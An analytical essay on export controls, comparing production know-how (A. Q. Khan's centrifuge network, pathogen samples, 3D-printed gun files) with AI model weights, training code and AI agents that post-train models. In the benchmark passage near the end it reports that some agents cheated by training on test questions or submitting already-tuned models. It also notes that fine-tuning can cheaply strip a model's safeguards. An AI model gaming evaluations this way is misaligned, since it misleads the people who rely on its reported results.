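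These rules are structured much like a black-box enrichment sale, but their main purpose seems to be keeping foreign buyers dependent on Chinese factories. Selling the product is part of China's strategy, since cheap imports give customers less reason to develop a rival process. A government that restricts know-how but sells the product freely may therefore be protecting its market position as well as, or instead of, safety.

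### Four reasons, and the Khan network

Four reasons for stricter control of production recur in these cases:

- **Quantity.** An army uses up its missiles, but a factory can replace them.
- **Improvement.** A manufacturer can change the design, while a user mostly has to accept it.
- **Independence.** A supplier can withhold spare parts or fuel from a customer, but has far less hold over a country that makes its own.
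- **Onward supply.** A new producer can sell to countries that the original supplier would have refused.

The career of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is a good test of all four. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, where he led an enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and a network of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship taking Libya centrifuge parts that a Malaysian company had made for the network. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

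The case most strongly supports onward supply as the reason. Technology from a single European company reached three more countries through a state that was never meant to have it. Something similar may have happened elsewhere. CSIS mentions an allegation that the Ching Feng missile, which Taiwan tested in 1978, derived from American technology and designs that Israel had passed on. If that is correct, even transfers between friendly countries can be hard to contain.

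Pakistan's experience also supports the concern about independence, since production capability made it less dependent on its suppliers, though not self-sufficient straight away. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant but withdrew under American pressure in 1978, before Pakistan had the plant. The Dutch government had no comparable way to withdraw the centrifuge designs. But for years Pakistan had to buy specialised parts from companies in Europe and elsewhere, and export controls slowed it down and made those purchases more expensive.

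Pakistan produced weapons material year after year, in quantities no single purchase could have matched, and moved on to better centrifuges. Iran started with the older design that the network sold it and later developed several more productive ones.

The four reasons apply only to countries that can use what they receive, and some cannot. Libya had money, designs, equipment and even documents describing a nuclear weapon, yet much of the equipment was still in crates when inspectors arrived, and the country never produced enriched uranium on any useful scale. Its programme ended early and might have succeeded with more time, but its purchases had clearly not given it a working production capability.

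### How much the documents convey

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapons design depends on judgement that people acquire by working with experienced colleagues, and that written records preserve only some of it. Their paper drew partly on interviews with American weapons designers. If the designers retired without training successors, a country might gradually lose the ability to design new weapons, even with its archives intact.

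Some of the evidence that know-how matters is historical. Soviet scientists had detailed information from spies in the American wartime project but still took about four years after 1945 to test a bomb, longer than the Americans had needed. Britain took until 1952, although British scientists had worked on the American project. These comparisons are suggestive, but they cannot isolate the effect of know-how, because both countries also had to build industrial plants and obtain material, which would have taken years even for a team that knew exactly what to do.

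An American experiment from the 1960s showed, however, that talented newcomers can replace some of the missing experience with time and effort. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They were trained scientists and did not have to manufacture anything, so the experiment is better evidence about design than about production.

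R. Scott Kemp made a broader criticism in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He studied the history of centrifuge programmes and found that small teams with modest resources had repeatedly developed basic machines without substantial foreign help. On this view, tacit knowledge is a real obstacle, but a determined state can overcome it by itself, and export controls on centrifuge technology protect less than governments assume. The finding concerns states that could support a team for years, and even a state can fail to develop centrifuges, as Libya did.

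In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, also published in 2014, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached conclusions closer to MacKenzie and Spinardi's. She compared the Soviet and American biological weapons programmes with smaller efforts, including those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Work that succeeded in one laboratory often failed in another, and moving a process between sites took experienced staff as well as written protocols. Secrecy and rigid hierarchies also kept scientists from sharing what they knew, so some well-funded programmes achieved less than their budgets would suggest.

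Critics of this position reply that biology is getting easier. Jonathan Tucker described the dispute in a 2011 essay, *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* One side expects kits, automation and commercial services to turn a specialist's craft into routine work, while the other expects new techniques to need new skills. Past programmes cannot settle this, because they relied on older tools. Ouagrham-Gormley's cases do establish that money and documents were often not enough with those tools.

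If this research is broadly right, a regulator has more reason to worry about a working plant or a long visit by experienced engineers than about a set of drawings. The missile regime's absolute ban on transferring factories and the American controls on defence services such as training both fit that ranking. But documents still save a capable recipient years of work. Khan's designs helped Pakistan a great deal, since it had the engineers and the money to use them.

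### A product that can be multiplied

All these rules depend on being able to tell a product from the means of making more of it. A disease-causing bacterium is both, because a laboratory that buys a sample can grow as much as it wants with ordinary equipment and some training.

In the 1980s the American Type Culture Collection, a nonprofit that supplies biological samples to researchers, sent cultures of dangerous bacteria to Iraq under US export licences. A US Senate committee published details of the shipments in 1994. Iraq later admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had run a biological weapons programme, and some of its stocks were grown from American samples. The amount shipped hardly mattered, because bacteria can be grown from a small sample. A licensing official who treated a vial as a small quantity of a product would have badly underestimated what Iraq was getting.

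Three of the four reasons for guarding production apply to such a sample. The recipient controls the quantity, does not have to go back to the supplier, and can give some away without having any less. The fourth reason, that the recipient can make improvements, applies less well. A laboratory can alter an organism, but having the sample provides little of the skill needed to do so in a planned way, and none of the skill needed to turn a culture into a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had cultures, money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known deaths.

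Governments have responded by controlling the sample as well as the equipment and technology. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items, lists dangerous pathogens alongside equipment such as fermenters. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government to hold or use the most dangerous pathogens, and needs approval to transfer them. Rules on possession make sense for something that any holder can multiply, because a control on the first shipment does not cover later transfers to other laboratories.

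Even so, growing a culture only gives a laboratory more of the organism it already has. To develop a substantially different one, the laboratory needs methods, equipment and experience that don't come with the culture.

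## When publication takes information outside export control

Licensing officials review an export by asking who will receive the item, in which country and for what purpose. Someone who posts a file on a public website cannot answer these questions, because anyone may download it. Governments could require a licence covering every country, but they do not control most published information. A US company may therefore need permission to email a controlled design to a factory in Germany but not to post it on a public website.

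### What counts as published

The Wassenaar list's general notes exclude technology and software "in the public domain", meaning anything available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright does not count as such a restriction. The technology note also excludes basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

The US equivalent, section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), excludes from export control unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on freely. Material sold by subscription qualifies if anyone may subscribe. Placing a document in a public library, handing it out at an open conference or posting it on a public website also counts as publication.

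A developer that makes applicants promise not to pass on its weights has not published them for the purposes of export control, even if it approves thousands of people. A licence that only limits commercial use probably doesn't stop the weights from counting as published, because recipients can still share the file.

The exemption covers only what the developer publishes, so publishing a model's weights does not exempt its unpublished training code. If the training technology is controlled, an engineer who answers a foreign laboratory's questions about a published recipe may still need a licence to share anything the recipe leaves out.

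The Commerce Department has not read section 734.7 as requiring permission for the first upload, although the phrase "has been made available" could be read that way. The exemption already applies when an author sends a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal editor or conference organiser, provided the author intends it to become public if it is accepted. Guidance that long accompanied the regulations also exempted technology that the transaction itself would make public.

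The State Department has taken a stricter view of its own weapons rules. It accepts that information already in the public domain is not controlled, but has maintained that people need approval to put technical data there. In 2015 it proposed adding this requirement to the regulations, but never finalized the change.

### Encryption source code

In the early 1990s the United States controlled encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the State Department refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech.

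In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the source code was expressive. It relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely, test them and let colleagues check them. The panel took no position on object code, since it had no evidence that people used it to express anything. The dissenting judge saw the source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics also learned from it.

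The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did. *Bernstein* therefore has no force as precedent, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but would need a licence for an electronic version. In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the export rules were nevertheless lawful.

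The government relaxed its rules before a court made a final ruling against them in either case. From January 2000 people could post encryption source code without waiting for approval, as long as they emailed the government a copy or the web address. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement except for non-standard cryptography, roughly methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. The notice lets officials see what people are publishing but gives them no power to stop it.

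### Files for making guns

In May 2013 a Texas company called Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days, the State Department told the company to take the files down because they might be technical data under the weapons export rules. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

Defense Distributed sued the State Department but failed to get a temporary order against it, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that dispute (CertPool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*). In 2018 the department settled and agreed to allow publication. Several states then sued to block it.

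In January 2020 the government moved most commercial firearms from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. The Bureau of Industry and Security said this did not deregulate them, but the move would have released gun files posted online from export control, because section 734.7 exempts published technology. The Commerce Department therefore added an exception. Software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), remains controlled when someone posts it online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool.

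A court order kept these files under the State Department's rules until 26 May 2021, when a Ninth Circuit decision took effect, according to the Federal Register (2021).

The exception covers files that let someone with the right machine make a gun without understanding the design. It does not cover a gunsmithing manual in a bookshop or a history of the Liberator, and it does not appear to cover a design that someone would have to convert before a machine could use it.

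| What someone posts online | What US export rules require |
|---|---|
| Most unclassified technology and software | Nothing |
| Source code for non-standard encryption | An email telling the government |
| Encryption object code | Public source code that meets the conditions for encryption |
| Machine-ready files for a gun, frame or receiver | Export authorisation, as for unpublished technology |

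The Commerce Department probably treated gun files differently because they are ready to use and also let people get around controls on who can buy a gun. A home-printed Liberator has no serial number, and nobody checks its maker's background. Readiness alone does not explain the difference, because encryption object code is also ready to run, and the department allows people to post it if they also make the source code public.

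Model weights have much in common with a machine-ready gun file. Ordinary inference software can load them, and the recipient need not know how the model works. They also let people avoid the checks of a hosted service. But a gun file is used to make a new object, while the weights already contain the model's abilities.

Training code resembles a gun file in another way, because running it makes something new. How ready the code is to use depends on the size of the model. With a complete recipe, training a model the size of Ai2's smallest Olmicro is not much harder than printing a pistol, but few recipients have the chips and staff to use a recipe for a leading model. A rule copied from the gun-file exception would therefore cover the weights of large models but probably not their recipes, and it might cover recipes for small models that pose little danger.

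### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Applied to an AI release, the argument against licensing has four premises:

1. Publishing the material communicates ideas or information to people.
2. A requirement to get a licence before publishing is a prior restraint, a kind of restriction that US courts presume unconstitutional.
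3. The government objects to what readers would learn. Courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny, which allows a restriction only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.
4. The licence requirement fails that test, for instance because a narrower rule would serve the same interest.

If the government objects only to what a computer could do with the material, the third premise fails. Courts then usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny.

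All four premises are strong for a research paper about training. A paper communicates ideas, and an official who blocks it does so because of what readers would learn. Courts have still made rare exceptions. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and the government dropped the case only after similar information appeared elsewhere. A paper on data mixtures would have to be extraordinarily dangerous to justify the same treatment.

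For training code, the first premise has good support from *Junger* and the reasoning in *Bernstein*. Researchers read code to find out exactly what other researchers did, including choices a paper may not mention. The third premise is weaker, as *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows. The Second Circuit accepted that code for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech when one programmer shared it with another. It still upheld a law against distributing the code because the law targeted the code's ability to unlock discs. The government could defend a control on training code in much the same way.

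The first premise is disputed for weights. According to NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, some commenters have argued that weights deserve the protection some courts have given open-source software. Rozenshtein disagrees, arguing that weights mainly serve as instructions to machines and are not in a form people can use to communicate. He compares the source code for a toy model, which anyone with basic Python can follow, with a list of its weights, which even a skilled engineer could not understand without running the model or analysing it computationally.

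He allows for two kinds of exception. A ban on distributing weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. But most people use models through hosted services and do not need the weights. Someone might also post weights to protest AI regulation. Courts would then have to consider the First Amendment, though the government could still win.

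The objection that people can't read model weights is weaker than it first appears. People learn little from reading a raw DNA sequence either, but publishing one is an ordinary part of science. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe something. That is true of most people who download them, but some researchers also study weights as scientific evidence of how models work.

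The recipient's purpose became more important in February 2026, when the Third Circuit decided a case about a New Jersey gun law. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that Defense Distributed had kept litigating after the federal settlement. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give files for printing guns to anyone in the state who is not a licensed or registered manufacturer. The law covers both design files and machine-ready ones.

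Writing for the court, Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that code falls under the First Amendment only when the use at issue expresses or communicates ideas. To decide this, a court looks at:

- the technical form of the code, such as source or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what purpose the code serves
- what, if anything, it communicates

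Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use. She relied instead on cases about aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical tools even though they contain information. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or how people used them, and it declined a chance to add those details. The court did not decide whether gun files can ever be speech.

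Under this approach, weights have a fair claim to protection when one research group sends them to another for analysis, and a weaker claim when a company offers the same file as a ready-made assistant. A public release serves both researchers and users, and Krause gave little guidance on such mixed cases. Training code that explains a published method has a stronger claim, because it is human-readable and written for other programmers. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concludes that the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code, but that much still depends on how expressive a judge finds the code.

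The Supreme Court may take up the question. In its August 2026 petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asked whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expression. The Court told New Jersey to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026). That is a necessary step towards hearing the case, but the Court rejects most petitions. A decision on gun files might not settle the status of weights.

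Other lawyers base their arguments on what a model produces. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. According to an essay on the legal site Lawfare, language models are themselves close to pure speech because people make them from human expression.

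Salib answers that nobody is speaking when a chatbot produces an opinion that neither its developer nor its user holds. He would give AI systems the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. Barthold's case for a right to receive ideas is also weaker for weights than for models in general, because a government can restrict downloads while still letting people use a hosted version.

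Together, these arguments give the written means to reproduce a model more protection than its weights. The missile regime bars transfers of production plants even when it might allow a missile sale. An American rule that followed this pattern, allowing free publication of weights but requiring licences for the means to reproduce them, would restrict the material with the stronger free-speech argument.

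### Procedural protections

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Including them is sensible for a government that wants its rules to last, because a court that later decided weights were speech could strike down a system without these protections.

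The usual model for procedural safeguards comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court to stop it. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected, and the courts must rule promptly. The *Bernstein* panel faulted the encryption rules for lacking such safeguards, partly because officials could delay some applications indefinitely.

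For weights, this would mean public criteria, a firm deadline and a quick appeal to a judge. Officials would probably want more time to test a large model than a film censor would to review a film, and they have a reasonable argument, since nobody can recall the weights after a mistaken approval. But if the deadline moved whenever officials wanted another test, they could block a release without defending the decision in court.

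### The incentive to publish

Suppose an American university has written training code that is subject to export control and wants to share it with one research group in Singapore. The university may need a licence to send the code privately. It could instead post the code publicly without a licence, even though this would also make it available to everyone in countries under a US arms embargo.

Exempting published weights from export control can discourage careful testing. A developer whose weights are controlled may need a licence to let a few foreign specialists examine them privately before release, but it could avoid the paperwork by skipping the examination and publishing. The 2025 US rule that first added model weights to the export control list included this exemption.

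The government's treatment of hosted models can sharpen this contrast. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

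Anthropic restored Fable 5 after nineteen days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the government for acting without public criteria and for reportedly giving the company as little as ninety minutes to comply. Yet on the ordinary reading of section 734.7, the export regulations would not have applied to the same models' weights if they had been posted for anyone to download.

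Anthropic had little reason to publish its weights to avoid export controls, because that would have given away what it sells. The incentive is probably weak for any company that earns its money from secret weights. It matters more to universities, nonprofits and open-weight developers, which already see benefits in publishing and might otherwise have chosen a limited release. The work of getting licences could lead them to publish openly instead.

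The exemption is justified partly because requiring a licence for material already in circulation would achieve little. That reason does not apply to the first upload, when the government could still prevent the material from spreading. The case for exempting the first upload has to rest on free speech and the benefits of open research, so it is stronger for papers and training code than for weights.

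A government could narrow the gap by making it easier to send controlled material to recipients it trusts, or by controlling selected files even after someone posts them, as the United States does with some files for making guns. Defense Distributed now turns away website visitors who are outside the United States, as well as anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. A developer could screen downloads of weights in the same way, but a single approved recipient could make the weights available to everyone by reposting them.

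## Whether model weights are a product, a design or a means of production

Export control lists treat a weapon, its drawings and the machines that make it as separate items. Model weights are hard to place among them because people run weights as they are and also use them to make other models. Four tests, applied to whatever someone holds, help to sort this out:

- Use: can the holder use the end product straight away?
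- Copies: can the holder make more of it?
- Improvement: can the holder make a better or different version?
- Independence: can the holder carry on if the supplier stops cooperating?

A finished product can be used immediately but gives its owner little ability to make more of it, alter it or replace it. A means of production, such as a rifle factory with no rifles in stock, cannot arm anyone today, but it can supply, alter and replace rifles for decades. A design does nothing by itself, but it makes copying and improving the product much easier for someone who has a factory.

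In the first three rows of the table, the end product is a rifle. In the other rows, it is the item itself.

| Item held | Use | Copies | Improvement | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Yes, with ammunition | No | Minor alterations | Until parts wear out |
| Machine tool | No | Yes, with drawings, steel and skill | Yes, with a new design | For rifles, but not for the tool's own spare parts |
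| Rifle's drawings | No | Yes, with a factory and skill | Yes, an engineer can revise them | Yes, with a factory |
| Compiled program | Yes, with a computer | Yes | Hard without the source code | For use, but not for updates |
| Pathogen sample | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes, by growing it | Only with separate methods and skill | Yes |
| Model weights | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | Yes, with data, chips and some skill | For running and adapting the model, but not for building its successor |

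The rifle and its drawings get nearly opposite answers, so a regulator can easily list them separately. A compiled program and a pathogen sample are harder to classify because each is a product that the holder can copy. Weights are harder still because the holder can also improve them. But each yes in the last row depends on something that the weights file does not contain.

### Running and copying the weights

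To run a model at a useful speed, a computer normally has to hold all the weights in the fast memory attached to its GPUs. The amount of memory is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often train with 16 bits per weight, but someone who has the weights can round them to 8 or 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. A model with one trillion weights needs 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory at 8 bits or 500 GB at 4 bits. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so running the model takes at least 13 chips at 8 bits or 7 at 4 bits. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the model would usually need two servers at 8 bits or one at 4 bits.

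Real models need slightly more memory. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Four-bit formats also store scaling numbers, which are used to recover approximate values. The format Cursor used for part of its own training keeps one 8-bit scale for every 16 values, which adds half a bit to each. At 4.5 bits per weight, Kimi K2.5 would take up 585 GB of the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s, leaving 55 GB for the working data of all conversations in progress.

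Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 32 billion of its weights, about 3%, for each token. This reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the next token may use different weights. A model with 32 billion weights in total would need only 16 GB at 4 bits per weight, which a good gaming graphics card can hold.

Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. Someone with a one-gigabit connection can send the 500 GB file in a little over an hour and still have the original. But a copy can't do any work until someone provides hardware to run it. Someone with one server can do no more with ten thousand copies than with one, unlike an army, which can arm more soldiers with more rifles. A regulator estimating how much a group could do with a published model would therefore have to count the group's chips rather than its copies.

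### Making one model from another

Fine-tuning continues the process that produced the weights. For each example, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error in the model's output, then adjusts the weight accordingly:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

After many such steps, the holder has a new file with the same layout, but the model behaves differently. It usually keeps most of what it had learned, because training starts from the old values and changes them gradually.

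Continued pretraining applies the same update to a much larger body of text, usually to add knowledge of a subject. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts instead of worked examples. In Cursor's version, the model tries a coding task several times and a program scores each attempt. If two of four attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.5. The program then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, by an amount that depends on how far each attempt's score is from the average.

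Training takes far more memory than running a model. A common setup keeps about 16 bytes for each weight, to store the weight itself, its gradient and some running averages. A trillion weights would therefore need 16,000 GB, the memory of 200 H100s. Some methods use less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small number of added ones. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical setting adds 131,072, which is less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. Someone who has the weights of two models that started from the same base can also merge them by averaging their weights, which needs no training.

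Further training can also remove a model's safeguards, often at little cost. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) conclude that safety tests on a published model reveal little about the versions other people make from it. A rifle's inspection certificate also stops applying if the owner rebuilds the rifle, but few owners can rebuild one, and they cannot send copies to thousands of people.

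### Products built on another developer's weights

Companies and researchers were already adapting large published models in 2025. That February, the US search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. At about the same time, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions (*s1: Simple test-time scaling*, 2025). Their model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. The final training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. The solutions came from a Google model, so part of the result is due to distillation.

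Cursor went much further with Composer 2, a coding model it launched in March 2026. It started from Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining on mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own editor. On CursorBench, a test made from its engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9.

The gains on public tests are less clear. In Cursor's own setup, Composer 2 scored 73.7 on a multilingual programming test, against 65.1 for Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on the same test, which would leave almost no improvement. On a test of command-line work, Composer 2 scored about 11 points above Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5. The model improved most at the kind of work Cursor had trained it to do.

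Cursor's launch post did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and explained that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

Composer 2.5 used the same Kimi checkpoint. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put 85% of its computing budget into further training. If the other 15% represents Moonshot's original training, Cursor used between five and six times as much computing power on the model as Moonshot did. By this measure, the weights were more like a rough metal casting that still needs machining than a finished product. But Cursor got more from Moonshot than the computing figures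 show, because it didn't have to collect general training data, design the architecture or pay for failed experiments.

These cases are evidence against part of an influential argument by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024). In *Open-Access AI*, they held that people who have the weights but not the training data can only tinker with a model. Even a brilliant engineer outside the company, they argued, could not have used Meta's Llama 2 to build a rival to its successor, Llama 3. They compared open weights to a compiled program. By contrast, they wrote, Apple could build its Darwin operating system on other people's work because it had the source code.

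Most of the computing power used for Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's changes to Moonshot's model, so it is hard to call them tinkering. Cursor didn't have Moonshot's training data, and it didn't need to understand individual weights because training adjusts them automatically. People who want to make a large change to a compiled program have no comparable method, so comparing weights to a compiled program understates how much someone who has the weights can change the model.

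Nobel and colleagues' argument that weights tie the holder to the original architecture is stronger. Ordinary further training changes the values of the weights but not their number or arrangement. Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. Cursor needs its own means of production for that model. Having Kimi's weights has probably helped it develop those means, because its staff could practise large-scale training on an existing base.

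The weights made Cursor partly independent. Moonshot could not take back files that were already public, and Cursor built two products from one checkpoint without waiting for a new release. But Cursor still relied on Nvidia for chips and on Fireworks AI for some of its training infrastructure. A licence can also limit independence, mainly for companies that can be sued. Nobel and colleagues note that Llama 3.2's licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta gave permission.

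### A capable model as production equipment

Some models can also do the work of building other models. Developers connect a model to a harness, a program that lets it run commands, edit files and see the results. Together, the model and harness form an agent. If an agent can do much of the work of training a model, its weights resemble a machine tool as well as a product.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on each new model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times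 speed-up.

Anthropic reported these results about its own products, and the speed-up depends partly on how inefficient the starting code was. The speed-up also applies to only one step of a project. If that step took half the project's time, making it 52 times faster would shorten the project by slightly less than half. Still, scores on the same test rose greatly within a year, which is good evidence that the models improved at this kind of work.

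Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own results and those of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

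An experiment outside Anthropic produced a complete, usable model. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four Claude Opus 5.5 agents post-train a small Alibaba base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Each agent had eight GPUs, starter code and public data, but no access to a stronger model and no research advice from people. After 104 hours, or about 3,300 GPU-hours, the agents' best model averaged 67.3 across six tests, up from 15.9. It scored 48.2 on a second set of tests that the agents did not know about. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 66.5 on the first set and 47.9 on the second.

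The whole campaign cost about $12,000. Much of the public data originally came from stronger models, so the agents benefited somewhat from distillation. They also merged each other's models, and every new best result after the 21st hour combined the training of several agents. Nobel and colleagues had doubted that people could combine improvements to open-weight models as programmers do with software, because nobody can predict what a change will do. The agents could not predict it either, but they could test each merged model and keep the ones that scored well.

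Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what good work looked like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of one unpublished paper each. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus GPU credits. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

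The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested sensible ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget for model use unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

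Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. That might have lowered the agents' scores by a point or two, but it probably does not explain why the scores were so low.

The rejected papers do not show that a capable model falls short of production equipment. Governments control exports of lathes even though a lathe cannot be used to decide which rifle an army needs. The results of Anthropic and of Zhou and colleagues concern the work a machine tool does, which is to carry out a process toward a goal that someone else has set. The results of Kirgis and colleagues concern the judgement needed to set that goal. This judgement is part of the know-how missing from a published recipe, and these agents did not supply it.

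### Open-weight models as production equipment

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so it can cut off anyone who uses Claude to build models. The question for release policy is whether people can also use published weights to build models.

In March 2026, AI agents could do only a little of the work of improving a base model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one H100 GPU to raise a small base model's score on a particular test. It used four base models and seven tests, and combined the results into a weighted average.

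| What produced the score | Average score |
|---|---|
| Developers' own instruction-tuned models | 51.1 |
| Agent running Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Untrained base models, with examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Agent running GLM 5 (open weights) | 13.9 |
| Agent running Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | 10.3 |
| Untrained base models, without examples | 7.5 |

The two open-weight agents improved the base models, but less than adding a few examples to the prompt could have. Part of their disadvantage may come from OpenCode, the general-purpose harness they ran in. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 7.7 in OpenCode and 19.7 in OpenAI's own harness. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already tuned. When Rank and colleagues detected cheating, they gave the run the untrained model's score.

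thezvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight successor to GLM 5, took first place on this test later in 2026, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. The same post notes that Claude Fable and GPT-5.5 did surprisingly badly, so the ranking may not reflect general ability. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* also ranks GLM-5.2 first, and adds that the weights are free for commercial use but that the developer has not disclosed the training data and methods specific to the model. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 therefore gets a means of training other models, but not the information needed to reproduce GLM-5.2 itself.

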